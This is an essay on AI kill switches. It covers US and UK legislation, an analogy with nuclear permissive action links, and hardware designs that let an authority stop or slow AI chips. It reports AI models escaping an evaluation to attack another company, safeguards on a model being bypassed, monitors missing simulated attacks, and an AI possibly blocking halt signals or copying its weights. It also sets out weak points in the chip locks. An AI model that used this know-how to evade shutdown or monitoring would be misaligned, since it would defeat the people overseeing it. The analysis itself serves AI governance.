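The most important difference between the bill and a hardware halt is that, under the bill, the secretary would have to act through a company. In the terms Lewis and Tertrais use for nuclear weapons, the secretary would have the legal authority to stop a model, while the company's engineers would keep the physical ability. Engineers who thought an order was absurd or illegal could refuse, and the company could fight the fine in court, which provides a crude check on the secretary. With a hardware halt, whoever controlled the signing keys could stop the chips without the company's help. This would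 be valuable if the company refused to act or had lost control of its own systems, but it would also remove the check. A halt authority with power over hardware therefore needs tighter limits than the bill places on the secretary.

### Incidents the bill might miss

Lieu and Moran say the bill would solve the problems in two recent cases (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), but its text doesn't fit either case well. In one, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The other was a dispute in June over two Anthropic models.

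The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means probing a system for flaws by attacking it in a controlled environment. OpenAI's models broke out during an evaluation of this kind. One of them was unreleased, and the bill covers only systems that a company makes available to others, as Broadband Breakfast points out. The department could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment and attacked a real company. But the bill does not define when a structured test ends, and the secretary might have to win that argument during an emergency. The draft that Lieu's office posted is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind.

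Some exclusion makes sense because developers provoke dangerous behavior in tests to find it, and they would test less if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown order. A narrower exclusion could exempt incidents only while they stay inside the test environment. The rule could also apply to models that a company uses internally, since an AI can escape before anyone has sold access to it.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

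The Anthropic dispute led to a real stop order from the executive branch. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the safeguards on its Fable 5 model. Without them, Fable 5 could identify security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. The Commerce Department responded by placing export controls on Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) dates the order to June 12 and the models' return to July 1.

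The department restricted access only for foreign nationals. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, Roll Call reported. Other graduated halts could fail in the same way. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend particular users, but that helps only if they can tell which users the order covers.

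Commerce also acted on looser grounds than the bill would allow, issuing the order after a report of a weakness without waiting for an incident. The same facts might not have been enough under the AI Kill Switch Act, because a model that someone tricks into helping with a cyberattack is not clearly pursuing a goal of its own. Lieu's office complained that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill would add a power that is clearer but, in this respect, narrower. It would also leave the export law in place, so an administration that found the new conditions inconvenient could keep using that law.

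The order also affected people outside the United States. On June 16, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, cited it as evidence that another government's decision could derail Britain's digital plans. Her speech is in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A national halt authority can cut off foreign users who cannot vote in that country and have no part in the decision.

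### A British proposal to shut down data centers

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed an amendment to the same British bill, which updates the country's cybersecurity rules. The amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would allow regulations that let the secretary of state shut down whole data centers or particular AI systems running in them. Eleven other Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members backed it.

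The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network, and that the result posed a "catastrophic risk". This could mean a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life. The amendment required some damage to a network but allowed ministers to act before a catastrophe happened. It did not require them to consult anyone first, but within seven days they would have to report to Parliament and take steps to arrange a debate in each house.

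Sobel's amendment covered the practical side of stopping and restarting more thoroughly than the American bill. Data center operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel open to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. They could reopen only after reporting on the incident and taking measures to prevent another. If an operator failed to comply, the government could close the premises or turn off the systems itself. The operator could then go to the High Court, which could cancel the government's requirements or order compensation. The American bill does not provide for compensation.

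Shutting down a data center comes closer to a hardware halt than an order about one model does, because it stops the machines whatever they are running. It can also disrupt unrelated services, since the same building may hold a hospital's records or a bank's payment systems. Even this amendment might not have covered an AI system that escaped from a laboratory, because its definition of an emergency included only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services.

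The House of Commons debated Sobel's amendment on June 16 but never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments that members voted on that day, and Sobel's is not among them. Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, that members of the House of Lords had also called for an AI kill switch.

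The UK government rejected the idea of a kill switch for dangerous AI. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a strong objection to using a British shutdown to stop a model running in another country. It is weaker when the dangerous system is running in Britain, and Sobel told the Commons that Greater London is Europe's largest data center market.

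Ministers chose to prepare for incidents in other ways. On October 12 the AI minister, Narayan, announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) a specialist government team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. A week later the government proposed its own amendment to help it learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

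### Slowing a launch and speeding up a halt

One of Lieu's bills would require a president to get Congress's approval before a nuclear first strike, while another would let a single cabinet officer shut down an AI system without anyone's approval. The two are consistent because each makes the cautious outcome easier to reach. A deadlock over approval would prevent a first strike, but it would leave a dangerous AI running. The same reasoning explains the first-use bill's exception for retaliation, which leaves the decision to the president because delay might be dangerous.

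Congress and the courts can correct a bad shutdown but not a nuclear strike, so it is reasonable to require consent before a strike and to accept review after a shutdown. Lieu's position is therefore consistent, even though someone could object that he does not trust the president to order a strike alone but is willing to trust the president's appointee to order a shutdown.

This argument depends on a halt being the cautious choice, which may become less true. If hospitals and power grids come to rely on a model, a sudden shutdown could kill people. The AI Kill Switch Act partly accounts for this by having CISA consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems. The more people depend on the chips, the stronger the case for requiring a second person's consent to a broad halt, even if one official can still order a small one.

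### Choosing a halt authority

The company that runs an AI system will usually be the first to notice that something is wrong. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed its procedures so that an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behavior. The responders must then pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. This is a sensible default because nobody has to be persuaded before the pause happens. A government would struggle to act as quickly, since a company could take up to 15 days to report an incident under the AI Kill Switch Act.

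A company also has reasons not to stop. A halt costs it money and may help its competitors, and its managers may be slow to believe that their own product is dangerous. The company will not always know that there is a problem. When Anthropic tested the monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, the monitors missed the same 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. An AI that had taken over the company's network might also interfere with its off switch. Companies should be able to stop their own chips at any time, but they should not be the only ones who can order a halt. Narayan similarly argues that the government cannot rely solely on developers to assess AI risks.

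A single official can compel a reluctant company and can act on intelligence that the company does not have. One person can also decide quickly, which is the argument for sole authority over nuclear retaliation, and a mistaken halt would be much less dangerous than a mistaken launch. It is clear afterwards who was responsible. However, the official could abuse the power, for instance to punish a company that has annoyed the government. The official could also wait too long, because everyone would see the disruption from a shutdown, but it might never be possible to prove that it had prevented a disaster. This risk is greater with a cautious politician, particularly in an administration that had promised rapid AI growth.

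A committee would make abuse harder but worsen the delay. If the AI Kill Switch Act required the commerce secretary and the intelligence director to agree, either could prevent a halt by refusing or by being out of reach. Their consent would be more useful for continuing a halt than for starting one. For example, one official could stop a group of chips for three days, after which the committee would have to approve any extension. If its members could not agree, the chips would restart. Restarting by default would suit a doubtful case but would be a bad rule for an AI known to be trying to escape, so the law might need a different default once investigators had confirmed the danger.

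An independent regulator could bring expertise and be less influenced by company profits and election campaigns. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, already has more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced models, but testing is different work from emergency command. A regulator with halt authority would need staff on duty at all hours and access to the companies' monitoring data. It would also raise the problem of civilian control in a new form, because the more its officials were protected from political pressure, the harder it would be for voters to hold them responsible for a disastrous shutdown.

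In the late 1940s, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept America's atomic bombs, while the president decided whether to use them. An independent regulator could likewise keep the signing keys for AI chips, while a politically accountable official ordered any halt. An official who wanted to misuse the power would then need the regulator's cooperation, and the regulator could not halt anything on its own initiative. To prevent the regulator from blocking an emergency halt, the law could require it to sign any authenticated order for a short, limited halt and let it refuse only a broader or longer one.

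## How permissive action links work

A permissive action link (PAL) lets one group hold a nuclear weapon while another holds the code that makes it usable. A regulator that kept the signing keys for other people's AI chips would divide control in much the same way. American engineers developed PALs around 1960, when the United States had loaded its bombs onto its allies' aircraft and had little means of stopping an ally from dropping them.

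### One soldier with a rifle

Several NATO air forces kept planes on "quick reaction alert", with American bombs attached and pilots ready to leave within minutes. In November and December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At one base, Agnew found a single American soldier, 18 or 19 years old, guarding the bombs with a rifle. In a 2005 interview for the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, Agnew recalled asking the soldier what he would do if the four pilots climbed into their planes and started to leave. Agnew thought the arrangement was obviously ridiculous.

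A transcript from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) shows that the committee's chairman, Representative Chet Holifield, regarded this as "just a token custody". He worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in which rebellious officers would seize the weapons. The lock's supporters in Congress were thinking mainly of allies and much less of rogue American officers.

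Agnew took the problem to Don Cotter, an engineer at the Sandia laboratory, which designed the weapons' non-nuclear parts. They built a trial lock and demonstrated it to the committee. The lock malfunctioned, showing a green light instead of a red one, so Agnew waited to see which light came on before explaining what it meant. The committee didn't notice and supported the idea.

Garwin (2015), in *Harold M. Agnew*, reports that Fred Iklé had proposed a similar lock at the RAND Corporation in 1958, before Agnew thought of it. Agnew learned of this only in 2012. Agnew and Cotter's device was first called a "preventive action link". Officers disliked both the name and the idea, but found "permissive" more acceptable.

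### The options Kennedy had

In July 1961 State Department lawyers supported an "interlock" on nuclear weapons, according to a summary of the State Department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961). President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way, the National Security Archive notes.

Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, what the locks would cost and how soon they could be ready. Wiesner's reply of May 29, 1962, accompanies the president's order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). It lists four possible purposes for a lock, in order of technical difficulty:

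- stopping one deranged person
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat
- making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force

Wiesner thought existing safeguards already dealt, at least in part, with the threat of a deranged individual. No lock then available could fully protect a stolen weapon, because that would require a mechanism to destroy the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock. He worked out what the best available equipment could do, rather than designing for any one purpose, and offered Kennedy five programs of increasing scope.

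| Option | Weapons that would get locks | Expected completion | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missile warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert | June 1963 | $3 million |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8 million |
| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces | December 1963 | $10 million |
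| IV | Option III, plus weapons of American forces committed to NATO, except American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15 million |
| V | Option IV, plus American systems in Britain and attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23 million |

On June 6, Kennedy chose the broadest option in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160). It committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use it. He also ordered urgent research on more advanced locks. His order did not cover the long-range missiles in the United States, and this omission became important in the later argument over Minuteman.

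The program received the highest national priority in March 1963, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). It cost more than Wiesner had estimated. Garwin, who worked on it with him, recalls a later White House calculation of $20,000 for each of 7,000 weapons, or $140 million.

### From combination locks to coded switches

Under Wiesner's program, most bombs and the longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number before the weapon could work. Some bombs could not easily take this device, so engineers would cover the socket for an essential plug with a mechanical combination lock. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would stay in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner considered all this a stopgap and wanted future weapons to have an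 electronic lock built in from the start.

Much of what the public knows about the later models comes from people outside the weapons program. Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher then at AT&T who has never held a security clearance, assembled the unclassified evidence in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004). He reports that PALs progressed from electromechanical devices to microprocessor-controlled ones, although half were still mechanical combination locks in 1981.

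Garwin says that PAL codes grew from four digits to six, and Bellovin says that recent codes have six or 12. A thief who could try a four-digit code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours, so a short code needs a limit on guessing. Later PALs disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts, and it stays unusable until the manufacturer rebuilds it.

This feature makes theft less useful, but it also lets a saboteur who knows no codes disable the weapon by entering wrong ones. A legitimate crew could do the same by accident if it received a garbled message. In the always/never dilemma, the designers accepted a slightly higher risk that a weapon would fail when authorized in return for a larger reduction in the risk of unauthorized use.

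Later PALs also respond to several codes. One code can arm a particular group of weapons, so the president can release some weapons and keep the rest locked. Other codes disarm a weapon, test the lock or replace the existing code. Replacing codes is useful when one may have leaked, or when a crisis has ended and too many people know the current ones.

### Why the lock belongs inside the weapon

Someone can defeat a lock by finding the code or bypassing the lock, and a longer code helps only against the first. If a PAL locked only the switch in the cockpit, a thief could take the bomb and attach another switch. Agnew's original report therefore proposed an electronic lock inside the weapon.

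Bellovin draws a general rule from this for computer security: "find the One True Mandatory Path — and block it." The lock has to interrupt something every detonation needs, at a point that can't be bypassed. He adds that the vital secret should not be inside the lock, because an attacker who captured one weapon could take it apart and learn how to arm it.

How current PALs follow this rule is classified. American weapons have safety devices called strong links, which keep stray electricity away from the parts that set off the explosion. Bellovin found hints in several public sources that a PAL controls one of these links, and he thinks a tamper-resistant skin protects both. This inference is reasonable, but nobody has confirmed it. He also considered a more elegant design, in which the code decrypts the timing of the detonation, but found no published evidence for it. After his research,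 he wrote that he still didn't "know anything definite on how PALs work".

A safety device and a PAL need different kinds of protection, even if they block the same path. A strong link, which is a safety device, opens only for a particular pattern of 24 bits that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. The pattern isn't secret because the link only has to guard against accidents such as fires and plane crashes. A PAL has to stop a person who can read manuals and try again, so its code must be secret.

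Experts differ on how well a PAL would resist a determined thief. Bellovin concludes that people could have bypassed the early models with difficulty, and that the newest model appears impossible to bypass. Agnew was less confident in 2005, saying that people with access to a weapon and enough time could get around even a clever lock, though they could not steal the weapon and use it right away. Even if he is right, a PAL gives the owner time to find a stolen weapon, so it complements guards but cannot replace them.

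### What a PAL leaves to people

A PAL checks the code entered, but not the identity of the person who entered it. A separate code on the president's card is used to establish that the president gave an order. A PAL also can't determine whether an order is wise or recall a weapon after launch.

An ordinary PAL can check a code but not who issued it. Public-key cryptography uses one key to sign a message and a different key to verify the signature. A retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency said that NSAM 160 had led the agency to invent this technique in the 1960s, but the claim is disputed. Bellovin found no sign of it in PALs, whose codes are too short for any known public-key system, and suggests that the agency may instead have invented digital signatures so that officers could prove who had issued an arming code. Engineers built a prototype public-key PAL in the late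 1980s, but the government never deployed it. An AI chip that verified signatures could tell whether a message was signed with the right key.

How much control a PAL provides depends on who holds the code. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold it, including the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer held it, he wrote, the weapons would be as ready for use as they were before the locks. The same hardware could therefore enforce control from Washington or do little more than make one officer open a safe. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, argued in a memorandum held by the National Security Archive that the lock's designers could not do their job well without knowing which level of command would have the code.

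The protection also weakens once the president has released the codes. War on the Rocks argues that American safeguards focus on the period before presidential authorization, and that the danger of an unauthorized launch is greater after a first limited strike. By then, some of the people holding weapons may know how to unlock them.

### Why officers resisted, and why some changed their minds

According to Agnew, the military was "tremendously opposed" to PALs. Officers felt the locks showed a lack of trust in them, and they asked what would happen if the code never arrived. Agnew replied that they were not supposed to use the weapons without a code. His answer addressed unauthorized use, but not what happens when a damaged network fails to deliver an authorized order.

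General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put this objection more carefully in the committee's closed session of September 1962. He accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of the weapons. But he expected communications to be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and did not want American troops to find their weapons useless because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. His worry was realistic, since the committee's inspectors had found a base on their tour that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

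The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was uneasy about how far Kennedy had gone. Holifield had wanted locks on weapons that allies might seize, but he saw no need for them on American ships, where he thought they could cause delay without preventing theft.

Wiesner had already offered a partial answer to the communications problem. A code could travel by the same route as the order to fire, and if the president could not send that order, he had no control over the weapons anyway. In an emergency, the president could also release the codes to officers in the field. This would restore the old state of readiness but give up the lock's protection during a crisis, when the risk of unauthorized use might be greatest.

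PALs were meant to reduce the danger of weapons in exposed places, but they also made it easier to put more weapons there. One Air Force general, John D. Stevenson, liked PALs from the start because he could spread his weapons among his forces without worrying that someone would use one, instead of keeping them locked up in a few places. Bellovin thinks this advantage eventually won over other generals, who could move weapons closer to the front with less fear that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

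Even in Europe, installing the locks took far longer than Wiesner had predicted. His schedule ended in August 1964, but Bellovin reports that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none in 1974.

The Navy's missile submarines had no comparable coded control for decades. No foreign troops held their missiles, which would have been hard to steal at sea. Sending a code to a submarine was also harder. Bellovin puts the speed of one radio link to submerged submarines at one bit a minute, so a 12-digit code would take about 40 minutes. Faster links exist, but they demand more of the submarine. By 1997 the Navy had added a use-control system to its submarine missiles. It appears to restrict launching the missile, whereas a PAL restricts arming the weapon.

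### The dispute over eight zeros

The best-known story about PALs concerns Minuteman, the land-based missile the Air Force began deploying in 1962. Blair (2004) wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had set the missiles' locks to 00000000 to get around them. Blair, a former Minuteman crew member, said the launch checklist required crews to make sure nobody had accidentally dialed in a digit other than zero. When he told Robert McNamara, who had ordered the locks as defense secretary, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

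A story that the Minuteman launch code had been eight zeros spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The military replied that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). It also said that crews must enable a missile before they can launch it, and that the control centers do not store the codes, according to Commonplace Facts (2020). An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares enabling a missile to cocking a pistol, since crews must still vote to launch it.

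Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. According to the Minuteman manual in force in June 1973, the eight code wheels on the crew's control panel would normally be set to 00000000. The launch checklist included a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. A revised checklist had added one by March 1978.

The most important evidence is Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a program to remove the enabling code from the launch control centers and install new panels. The centers must therefore have held the code before the program. After the change, crews would receive it only in a message authorizing a launch.

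Blair has the better case on the main point, which is that the crews already had everything they needed to enable their missiles before the change in 1977. The Air Force's denial could still be true in a narrow sense if the zeros were just the normal position of the wheels and turning the switch released a different code stored in the equipment. Blair, who operated the panel, rejects that reading. Even if it were correct, the crews would not have needed a code from anyone else, so the panel still would not have stopped them.

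The panel was probably not a PAL, although both Blair and McNamara called it one. A PAL is in the weapon and keeps it from arming, whereas this panel was in the crew's bunker and controlled whether the missile would accept a launch command. NSAM 160 applied only to weapons sent to NATO. In August 1963, officials were still waiting for a feasibility study before deciding on PALs for these missiles, according to a summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The story is therefore poor evidence that the locks on weapons in Europe had trivial codes, though it is good evidence of what can happen when the people who operate a lock do not want it.

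### Operators who do not want the lock

Strategic Air Command defeated this safeguard by having the locks installed as ordered and then choosing a setting that left them with no effect. In Blair's view, its commanders worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock interfering with a wartime order. McNamara had seen to the installation, but for years he didn't know that the locks did nothing. To find the problem, an inspector would have had to test whether a missile could be enabled without a code from outside, because counting the installed locks would not have revealed it.

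A company running AI chips would have a similar motive to weaken a lock. It would lose money whenever a chip license arrived late, so it would want licenses that lasted for months, or a stock of spares. Either would keep its data center running through a network failure, but also through an emergency halt. The company should therefore not choose these settings, and the halt authority should regularly withhold a license from a few chips to check that they stop.

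The Minuteman lock became a real barrier when Strategic Air Command had its own reason to want one. Blair had been pressing the Air Force about terrorists since 1974, but the command's history attributes the change to a plan to save money by using fewer crews. Each crew would be on alert more often, so the command planned to let one member of each pair sleep on duty. Requiring a code from outside would stop the one who was awake from misusing the panel.

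General Stevenson had likewise favored PALs because they let him spread out his weapons. A government could make chip companies a similar offer, such as allowing exports to more countries if the chips had a lock that passed regular tests. Companies would then have a reason to keep the lock working. The offer would carry the same risk as dispersing the weapons did, because more chips would end up in places where the lock was the main protection.

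## How AI chips could be locked or stopped

Engineers have designed several locks for AI chips and built small versions of some. The designs differ most in what a chip does when no message arrives. Some chips run until they receive an off signal, so a network failure during an emergency may leave a dangerous AI running. Others need a license to keep running, so a network failure on an ordinary day may cut off users who have done nothing wrong.

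### A lock that needs regular permission

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls Petrie's embedded off-switch of 2025 the most detailed design for a hardware kill switch. It would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each accelerator. Each block performs some simple job that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data to the left or right. The blocks work independently, and each goes through the same steps:

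1. The block generates a random number 128 bits long.
2. The chip collects these numbers from its blocks and sends them to the authority that issues licenses, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authority signs a license for each number with its private key and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and confirms that the license matches its number. If so, it adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
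5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing its job until another valid license arrives.

The random number keeps an owner from using the same license twice, because the block requires a different number the next time. Petrie puts the chance of a new number matching an earlier one at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, even after 36 trillion licenses. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use roughly that many licenses in five years if each block's license were renewed twice a day.

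The chip holds only the public key, so an attacker who takes it apart finds no secret, as Bellovin recommended for PALs. Petrie's design blocks thousands of paths, rather than the single mandatory path that Bellovin's rule calls for. A thief would have to defeat most of these blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, because a chip with broken parts gives wrong results. A well-timed voltage pulse can sometimes make one circuit skip a check, but doing this to thousands of circuits at once would be very hard. Petrie also suggests a detector that resets the allowance when it senses such an attack, much as later PALs disable a weapon after too many wrong codes.

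The blocks would take up little space. Checking a signature requires about 9,000 logic gates, which brings a block to about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or roughly 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. The harder problems are persuading chip designers to cooperate, fitting the blocks into a crowded layout, and making sure that a faulty block doesn't stop a legitimate user. Owners who keep their data centers off the internet might also object to a chip that regularly has to send data out.

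Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block, in case someone finds a flaw in one of them. Some would use different signature methods, and others would compare long lists of secret bits without using cryptography. The blocks without cryptography might need a new license only once a month. This wouldn't slow an ordinary halt, because the chip fails as soon as the license for any essential kind of block runs out. But if an attacker had defeated all the blocks with short licenses, the halt could take a month.

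The 2025 paper describes this design but reports no chip or simulation. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a working example of permission to compute on a much smaller scale, using a gate on an FPGA (a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture). The gate sits on the only route between the processor and a small AI accelerator, so it follows Bellovin's rule closely. A separate authority encrypts and numbers each approved job. The gate checks the whole job, confirms that its number is higher than any it has accepted before, and only then starts the accelerator.

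In tests with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job. Its weak point is the reset, because anyone who can reset the chip and load a new key controls the gate. One pass of the model takes 210 jobs, and each needs its own approval. If the authority stopped approving jobs, either deliberately or because its service was interrupted, the accelerator would stop almost immediately, unless the authority had approved some jobs in advance.

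### A message that stops the chip

Petrie objects to a pure off signal because it can't reliably reach a hidden chip. The owner can block the signal by unplugging a cable, without breaking any cryptography. This objection is decisive for stolen and smuggled chips, which are Petrie's main concern.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a senior thesis at Princeton University, covers the case where the AI itself may try to get around the controls. When an outside monitor determines that the AI has to stop, it sends a 64-byte encrypted trigger. A circuit on the chip scans the data going to memory for the trigger and checks it against a secret key stored on the chip. A counter rejects triggers that someone has recorded and sent again. If the trigger passes, the circuit disables or slows the chip. Neither the operating system nor the AI can see the circuit.

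Forzani wrote and verified the circuit in the kind of code engineers use to produce a chip, using two GPU designs called TinyGPU and VortexGPU. GPUs, or graphics processors, are the most common type of AI accelerator. The check took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond at the speed of a modern GPU, and the circuit would occupy less than a millionth of the chip's area. Nearly all the delay in a real halt would therefore come from deciding to send the trigger and getting it to the chip.

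Getting the trigger to the chip is the difficult part if the AI controls the software along the way. Forzani tried hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking sentences that reveal it only after a language model has processed them. But a statistical test for unlikely wording could detect the sentences, and the program that decoded them produced a different pattern of activity from normal use. A capable AI might learn to recognize either sign and block the message.

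Unlike Petrie's main design, this one also stores a secret on every chip. If many chips shared one key, someone who extracted it from one chip could send false triggers to the rest. A smaller problem is that the trigger works as a toggle. If a second valid message turns the chip back on, an operator who isn't sure the first one arrived can't safely send another. Separate "stop" and "resume" messages would avoid this.

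The same research group has studied slowing chips instead of stopping them. *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), another Princeton thesis, presents a circuit that removes part of a GPU's fast memory while the GPU is running. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulates a range of such cuts on a model of Nvidia's A100. Cutting one resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80 percent, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond.

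The effect of restricting a chip's memory depends on what the AI is doing. Shrinking the L2 cache, a shared store of memory, slowed the stage in which a model reads its input but had almost no effect while it was writing its answer. Making the cache slower to respond mainly slowed the writing stage. A halt authority would need both controls to slow a whole conversation. Even then, slowing an AI would only delay an escape, since an AI running at a fifth of its usual speed still finishes an hour's work in five hours.

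### Which nuclear practice each design resembles

Like a PAL, a chip license blocks use by default. Without the right code, the weapon can't be armed and the chip can't compute, so no one has to send a message to prevent dangerous use.

Strategic Air Command's bombers followed a similar rule during the Cold War. On a warning of attack, they could take off and fly toward the Soviet Union, but at a set point they had to turn back unless they had received a coded order to continue, so a radio failure would send them home. This let commanders protect the bombers from being destroyed on the ground without committing to war. The go order is in some ways a closer model for a chip license than a PAL is, because it must arrive by a deadline. A weapon unlocked with a PAL code stays unlocked until someone locks it again, while a licensed chip needs new authorization each time its allowance runs out.

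An off signal is more like a launch order, because nothing happens if it gets lost. But it could be harder to deliver, because missile crews listen for their orders on equipment designed to receive them, whereas a chip's owner, or the AI running on the chip, may try to block the signal.

The permissive action link is a model for permission to compute, under which a chip is stopped by withholding permission. Putting a similar lock on the order to stop would make the safe action harder to take. An off signal needs a signature to prevent forgery, but the halt authority should be able to produce one easily.

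General Lemnitzer objected to PALs because the loss of a headquarters could leave weapons useless. The objection applies equally to a data center that gets its licenses from a single office. Petrie considers a worse case, in which an attacker destroys every copy of the signing keys. All the chips would then stop permanently, because their public keys are built into the circuit and nobody can change them. Encrypted backups in several distant places guard against this, but each extra copy is another that a thief could steal.

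### How long a license should last

The length of the license determines how quickly a halt takes effect. Suppose each license lasts for a time *T*, and chips use their allowance at a steady rate and renew only when it runs out. If renewals are spread evenly over time, then when the authority stops signing new licenses, the time left on any one chip is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T*. After a time *t*, a share *t*/*T* of the chips has stopped. The average chip stops after *T*/2 and the last one after *T*.

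Petrie's estimate of 36 trillion licenses assumes one every 12 hours. Petrie's earlier design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), uses longer licenses. The example license in that paper covers 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, or about six or seven days on a chip running at 1.7 to 2 billion cycles a second.

| | 12-hour license | 7-day license |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until a chip stops | 6 hours | 3.5 days |
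| Time until the last chip stops | 12 hours | 7 days |
| Chips stopped after 1 hour | 8 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Chips stopped after 1 day | all | 14 percent |
| Renewals per chip each year | 730 | 52 |

The table also applies to accidental halts, because a refusal to sign and a broken network have the same effect on the chip. If the authority's servers go down for a day, every chip with a 12-hour license stops, compared with about one in seven of those with a seven-day license. An outage longer than *T* stops every chip. Petrie therefore suggests licenses that last for days, to allow time to restore communications, and emergency routes such as satellite links or carrying the licenses to the data center on a storage device.

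Large training runs would stall long before most of their chips' licenses expired. If 10,000 chips are working together on 12-hour licenses with staggered renewals, about 14 chips a minute drop out once the signing stops. A job that needs all of them would stall almost immediately. This is welcome in an emergency, but a brief signing outage could also interrupt the run, so companies would probably want to renew early.

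Renewing a license early lets chips keep running through a short outage, but the margin that protects users also delays every halt by the same amount. Suppose that chips renew a 12-hour license whenever six hours remain, and that the allowance can never exceed 12 hours. An outage of less than six hours then stops no chips. But because the chips always have between six and 12 hours left, a halt has no effect for the first six hours, and chips take nine hours on average to stop.

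These limits also depend on what the chip counts. The embedded off-switch counts operations, so a chip working at a tenth of its capacity could make a 12-hour allowance last five days. The total amount of computing is still limited, which may be enough to prevent a secret training run but is less useful if an AI needs only a little computing to do harm. The earlier design counts clock cycles, which follow elapsed time more closely and would suit an emergency halt better, though a trustworthy clock on the chip would be better still.

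An owner might also build up a reserve. Petrie warns that owners of chips with the earlier design could save unused licenses, and suggests that regulators demand proof of use before issuing more. In the embedded off-switch, each license fits only one random number, so saving spare licenses would be useless. But every license adds to the existing allowance, so an owner might request several in a row. For *T* to be a real limit, the authority would have to ration licenses or the block would have to cap its allowance.

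A twelve-hour license might expire too late to stop an AI from escaping. A model with one terabyte of weights could copy them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. But if the license lasted only 15 minutes, small network faults could shut down chips by blocking renewal. It makes more sense to send an off signal to the chips that the authority can reach and rely on license expiry for the rest. The license could then last several days, because the authority could still use the off signal in the first hour.

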